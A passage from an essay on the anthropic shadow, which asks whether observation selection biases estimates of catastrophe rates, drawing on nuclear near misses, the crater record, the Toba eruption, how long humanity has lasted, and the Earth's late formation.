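The post also asks why the two World Wars happened if selection hides wars that set humanity back. A defender can answer that they killed only a few per cent of the people then alive, so r was close to 1 and selection would barely hide them. But then selection would also do little to hide a war that killed a quarter of humanity. A commenter argued that, by the logic of selection, someone born to a Native American people should expect to live in a world where Europeans failed to colonise the Americas, because more Native Americans would be alive in it. That person knows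 from ordinary history that the Europeans succeeded.

### What the near misses can tell us

Selection can hide an accident only if the accident would have reduced the population. One reader of *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* raised this as a problem for the 1961 crash in North Carolina. If the plane's nuclear bombs had gone off, the Americans might well have realised that the bombs were their own. The population would then have been almost unchanged, and plenty of people would now live in worlds where a bomb had exploded by accident without starting a war. So if accidental nuclear detonations were likely, we should expect to find one in our history, but there has never been one on American soil.

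Suppose there were ten such accidents, each with a 50 per cent chance of a detonation, and that half of all detonations led to war. Only about 1.7 per cent of people in worlds without a war would then have a history with no detonation. This figure doesn't depend on how many people a war would have killed. Reed answers that the United States would probably have blamed the Soviet Union, so nearly every detonation would have led to war. Reed admits to having no good way to test this, and says that a single accidental detonation would have changed the assessment significantly. A simpler explanation is that the chance of a detonation in each accident was below 50 per cent.

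Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, has used near misses to look for the selection effect, as he described in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. If a war would kill everyone, most histories that come close to war end with no observers, so survivors should find few near misses in their past. If a war would kill only some people, the effect is weaker. Nuclear arsenals grew and shrank over the Cold War, so if the effect were strong, the record should show the fewest near misses when there were the most warheads. Sandberg found roughly the opposite and concluded that the effect is mild.

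A weakness of the test is that more warheads also mean more opportunities for accidents, which could hide a real shortage of near misses at the height of the Cold War. Sandberg called the result a very weak update and said he wouldn't take it to disarmament talks in Geneva.

Sandberg estimated the risk before any correction at 0.1 to 1 per cent a year. He started by treating every yearly risk as equally likely, then took account of 70 years of peace. He thought correcting for selection would probably not even double the estimate. The SSA calculation for people alive now in many worlds gives a similar answer. With Sandberg's starting assumption, the median estimate is roughly ln(1 + 1/√r) ÷ T, where ln is the natural logarithm. For T = 70 years of peace, that is about 1 per cent a year with no selection effect, 1.1 per cent if r = 0.75 and 2 per cent if r = 0.1.

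## The geological record: impacts, recovery times and estimates of catastrophe rates

Given enough time, a planet can recover from a disaster far worse than a nuclear war. Whether we could find a catastrophe in our past therefore depends on when it happened as well as how bad it was. Ćirković and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram that plots the severity of events against time, with a sloping line they call the anthropic compatibility boundary. We could find events below the line in our record, but events above it would have left nobody here to find them. The line falls towards the present because the Earth has had less time to recover from recent disasters.

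Their example starts from a half-joking suggestion that some dinosaurs might have evolved intelligence before an asteroid or comet hit the Earth 65 million years ago. If they had, the impact would have killed every observer alive. New observers probably couldn't have evolved within two million years, since recovery from a mass extinction seems to take tens of millions of years. But the impact didn't prevent observers from living one million years ago. A bigger impact would need a longer recovery. Ćirković and colleagues think we could never find traces of a 100-kilometre object that struck in the last million years, or even in the last 545 million.

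The survival probability Q is therefore lower for recent events than for old ones of the same size. Suppose that impacts of a certain size happen once every 100 million years. An impact in the last 50 million years leaves a 10 per cent chance of observers today, and an earlier one leaves a 90 per cent chance. On inhabited planets, the average recorded rate will then be one such impact per billion years for the recent period and one per 111 million years before that. Impacts will seem to have become nine times rarer even though the true rate never changed.

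The opening post of the LessWrong thread *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* concludes that we can't rely on an apparent fall in the risk. But a Martian geologist with the same record would also have to decide whether impacts had become rarer or the Earth had been lucky. By Thomas's argument about supervolcanoes, we should draw the same conclusion as the Martian, because once we know the date and size of every impact, the underlying rate has no further bearing on whether anyone survived them.

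### Disasters that helped observers to evolve

The 2010 model treats our existence as certain if the catastrophe doesn't happen. That assumption is doubtful for the impact that killed the dinosaurs, because their extinction cleared the way for mammals. The object was 10 to 20 kilometres across. Ćirković argues that only a narrow range of sizes at that date could have led to humans, because a much larger object would have done too much damage and a much smaller one would not have caused the right extinctions.

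A disaster like this can have an observer ratio r above 1, meaning that we should expect more observers today with it than without it. The bias then reverses, and the disaster looks more likely than it was. If half of 1,000 planets suffer an impact, and observers evolve on 40 per cent of the planets that were hit and 10 per cent of the rest, then 200 of the 250 inhabited planets have an impact in their past. That is 80 per cent, although the true chance was 50 per cent, so the overconfidence factor η is 0.5 divided by 0.8, or 0.625.

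Ćirković accepts this possibility in a footnote. Any species that studies its own evolution will find that past disasters were strong enough to make its evolution possible, even if such disasters are much rarer on most planets. He calls the effect extraordinarily hard to quantify. It isn't clear whether another intelligent species would have evolved without the impact, though he thinks it unlikely that one would have evolved by about the time we did. The sign of the bias could therefore differ from one disaster to the next. If the cancellation argument is right, neither kind of bias affects a rate estimated from the full record.

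### Can the shadow be seen in the crater record?

Ćirković and colleagues think the Earth Impact Database, a catalogue of known craters, may illustrate their sloping boundary. They plotted the size of each crater against its age and found no points in the corner for large, recent impacts. The only clear outlier was Chicxulub, the crater left in Mexico by the impact 65 million years ago.

The lack of large, recent craters is weak evidence of an anthropic shadow because large impacts are so rare. If an impact like Chicxulub happens once every 100 million years on average, there is a 52 per cent chance of seeing no others in the 65 million years since, even without an anthropic shadow. One commenter in the LessWrong thread complained that the pattern in the original plot depended on just two very large, old craters.

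The same commenter then plotted the data again. In the first attempts, the software misread ranges in the database as single numbers. It read the age of the Dhala crater in India, between 1,700 and 2,100 million years, as 17,002,100 million, and a crater 6 to 13 kilometres wide as 613 kilometres wide. With these errors corrected, the full plot showed even less sign of a shadow than the original, and one impact now lay in the supposedly empty corner. The craters since Chicxulub did seem to get smaller towards the present, but mostly because of the three largest. The commenter saw no pattern in the last three million years and described the evidence overall as a "faint sign".

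An earlier version of these plots used a logarithmic time axis, which gives the period from 1 to 10 million years ago as much space as the period from 100 to 1,000 million. Another reader pointed out that this alone creates a downward slope. If large craters form at random, one every two million years on average, the first period will contain four or five and the second about 450. Large craters will seem to die out before the present, and larger, rarer ones will seem to die out earlier. The plot in the 2010 paper apparently used a linear time axis, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

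The Moon offers a better test in principle. Impacts there don't threaten anyone on Earth, so a strong shadow should make recent large craters scarcer on Earth than on the Moon. Ćirković and colleagues thought the comparison impractical because nobody could precisely date a large set of lunar craters, and most of the big ones formed between 4.0 and 3.8 billion years ago, when impacts were unusually common. Counting craters of each size without dating them gives only an average over time, which could hide a recent change. A commenter in the LessWrong thread said that the records of the Moon, Mars and Jupiter showed no heavy bias, but based this only on a general familiarity with the literature.

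The anthropic shadow may not matter much for estimates of current impact risk, because telescopes now give us more information than craters do. Tegmark and Bostrom say in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that we have good direct measurements of how often impacts happen, free from selection effects.

### What happened to people after Toba

Most research since 2010 suggests that Toba had a much milder effect, at least in Africa, than the crash to about 1,000 people described as conceivable in the 2010 paper. National Geographic (2018) reported on a site in South Africa where artefacts suggest that people thrived after the eruption. The magazine also noted that modern humans descend from a population of only thousands, but a population can be small for reasons unrelated to a volcano. *Toba super-eruption unveils new insights into early human migration* (ASU News, 2024) reports that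 people also adapted and survived at a site in north-western Ethiopia, and the scientific paper on that site, *Adaptive foraging behaviours in the Horn of Africa during Toba supereruption* (2024), describes intensive foraging along a river. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) found that people lived in northern India, much closer to the volcano, both before and after the eruption.

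The most detailed evidence of how the Toba eruption affected climate comes from Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania, where sediment settles in yearly layers. *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (Park, Lane and colleagues, 2026) examines the layer containing Toba's ash and the sediment from the years around it. The researchers estimate that the eruption cooled the area by about 0.5°C at most and caused a drought of less than two years. They think the eruption is unlikely to have significantly affected people in Africa, though the effects may have been worse where the ash was thick, such as in parts of India.

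Some researchers still take the near-extinction hypothesis seriously. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* reports a gap in the archaeological record of south-eastern Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago and suggests that Toba may have wiped out the local population. But the gap could have many causes, and a local extinction is compatible with people doing well elsewhere. *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan* found that after that huge eruption 7,300 years ago, populations right next to the volcano collapsed while some others nearby grew.

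We can't judge how dangerous Toba was from human survival alone, because someone had to survive for us to ask. But our existence didn't require people to thrive, or other species to escape unharmed. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, make this point using the great apes, most of which show no sign of a population crash at the time. They add that a brief, severe disaster with a fast recovery remains possible, but the lack of wider damage makes it less likely that humanity survived only by extraordinary luck. If the chance of surviving an eruption like Toba, Q, was 0.9 or higher, as this evidence suggests, η falls from 5.5 to at most 1.06, with P still at 0.5.

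### How long humanity has lasted

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including unknown ones, from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). A species therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of lasting 200,000 years if the rate is 1 in 87,000 a year, and a one in a million chance if it is 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Starting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the first bound to 1 in 870,000.

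They then test whether selection could have distorted these bounds. A species may need a long time to develop language, writing and science, in which case any species able to study its past will have a long one. They model this by adding a step that a species must reach before it can make observations, and consider only species that reach it. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, even an extremely slow rate changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The first bound rises to about 1 in 53,000 and the second to about 1 in 12,000.

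The effect is small because a species that faces a high risk has to reach the step quickly or not at all. If such species typically last 1,000 years, those that become observers will usually do so after about 1,000 years. Their members will see a short history, whereas ours is long.

The result changes if the step takes a fixed time. If every species needs almost 200,000 years before it can study its past, then our survival for 200,000 years is almost no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this model is implausible. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is less than 1 in 200 million. Such a high risk would be credible only if becoming observers early were even less likely. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe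 and western Asia.

They also check their bounds against evidence that selection should affect less. The fossil record suggests that a typical mammal species faces an extinction risk of at most about 1.8 in a million per year, and the median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years. All of these figures fall well within the bounds.

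Thomas agrees with the original bounds but thinks the correction is a mistake even in the fixed-time model. By considering only species that become observers, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat a long survival as given, although it is itself evidence of a low risk. We also know that humans became observers within the first 200,000 years and not merely at some point. The probability of everything we know is

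F(t) × e^(−μt),

where F(t) is the chance of becoming observers within t years, given survival for that long. F(t) doesn't depend on μ, so it has no effect on the comparison between extinction rates. The uncorrected bounds stand, however long it takes to invent science. In practice, the dispute makes little difference here, because both sides accept bounds within a factor of two of each other unless the time needed is almost fixed.

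### The Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's formation date to estimate the rate of events that would sterilise a whole region of space. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than many other habitable planets. If sterilising events were common, few regions would have lasted long enough to produce late planets with observers, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth's late formation is therefore evidence that such events are rare.

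To quantify this, they multiply an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region has escaped sterilisation until then, where τ is the average time between sterilising events. If τ were below 2.5 billion years, an observer would have less than a 5 per cent chance of being on a planet that formed as late as ours. They therefore exclude values below 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence, and values below 1.1 billion years at 99.9 per cent confidence.

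Thomas objects that this method, too, takes the existence of observers as given and so discards the most direct evidence, which is that no sterilising event has happened here in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. The chance of that is e^(−13.7/τ), which falls below 5 per cent when τ is less than about 4.5 billion years. Counting all the evidence therefore gives a longer minimum timescale than the 2.5 billion years that Tegmark and Bostrom reached by trying to avoid the shadow.

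Vacuum decay is the hardest case because it spreads at the speed of light, so we can't see it happening elsewhere. If planets sometimes turned into black holes, we could learn something from the fact that neighbouring planets haven't. Ćirković and colleagues reject Hut and Rees's cosmic-ray argument for the safety of particle accelerators because vacuum decay leaves no survivors. They raise the same objection to the 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider. If Thomas is right, the Earth's long survival does count in favour of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom reach a reassuring answer either way. If natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, then a natural rate below one per billion years puts the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

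### How large the correction is when there are survivors

Suppose geologists find an event in a tenth of all periods. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow would correct this observed frequency, f, to f ÷ (Q + (1 − Q)f), using the formula from the supervolcano case.

| Survival probability Q | Rate if you accept the shadow | Rate if Thomas is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | about 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | about 0.1 |
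| 0.1 | 0.53 | about 0.1 |

The first correction is too small to notice in practice. A single event in about ten periods, as in the supervolcano case, makes the rate uncertain by far more than this correction. Even ten events in 100 periods leave a 95 per cent range for the rate of about 0.06 to 0.17, which almost reaches the corrected rate for a Q of 0.5.

There are also errors in dating and counting. Some craters in the Earth Impact Database are dated only to ranges as wide as 3 to 95 million years. Jetsu, in *The "human" statistics of terrestrial impact cratering rate*, traced the strongest apparent cycles in the crater record to the rounding of ages to whole numbers. It can also be unclear what counts as one event. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* argues that Toba's activity around the time of the famous eruption probably consisted of six eruptions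 over about 10,000 years. Erosion also destroys evidence, and Ćirković and colleagues note that any shadow would add to this loss. If half of all past events have left no trace, the true rate is twice the observed one, which is a larger correction than the one for the shadow when Q is 0.5.

Published estimates for supervolcanoes differ by much more. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two figures for eruptions of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres, one every 1.1 million years and one every 17,000 years, a 65-fold difference. For rare events, the shadow could produce an error that large only if humanity had about a 1.5 per cent chance of surviving each one. But if the higher frequency is right, our species has already survived about 12 such eruptions, so they can't usually be nearly that deadly.
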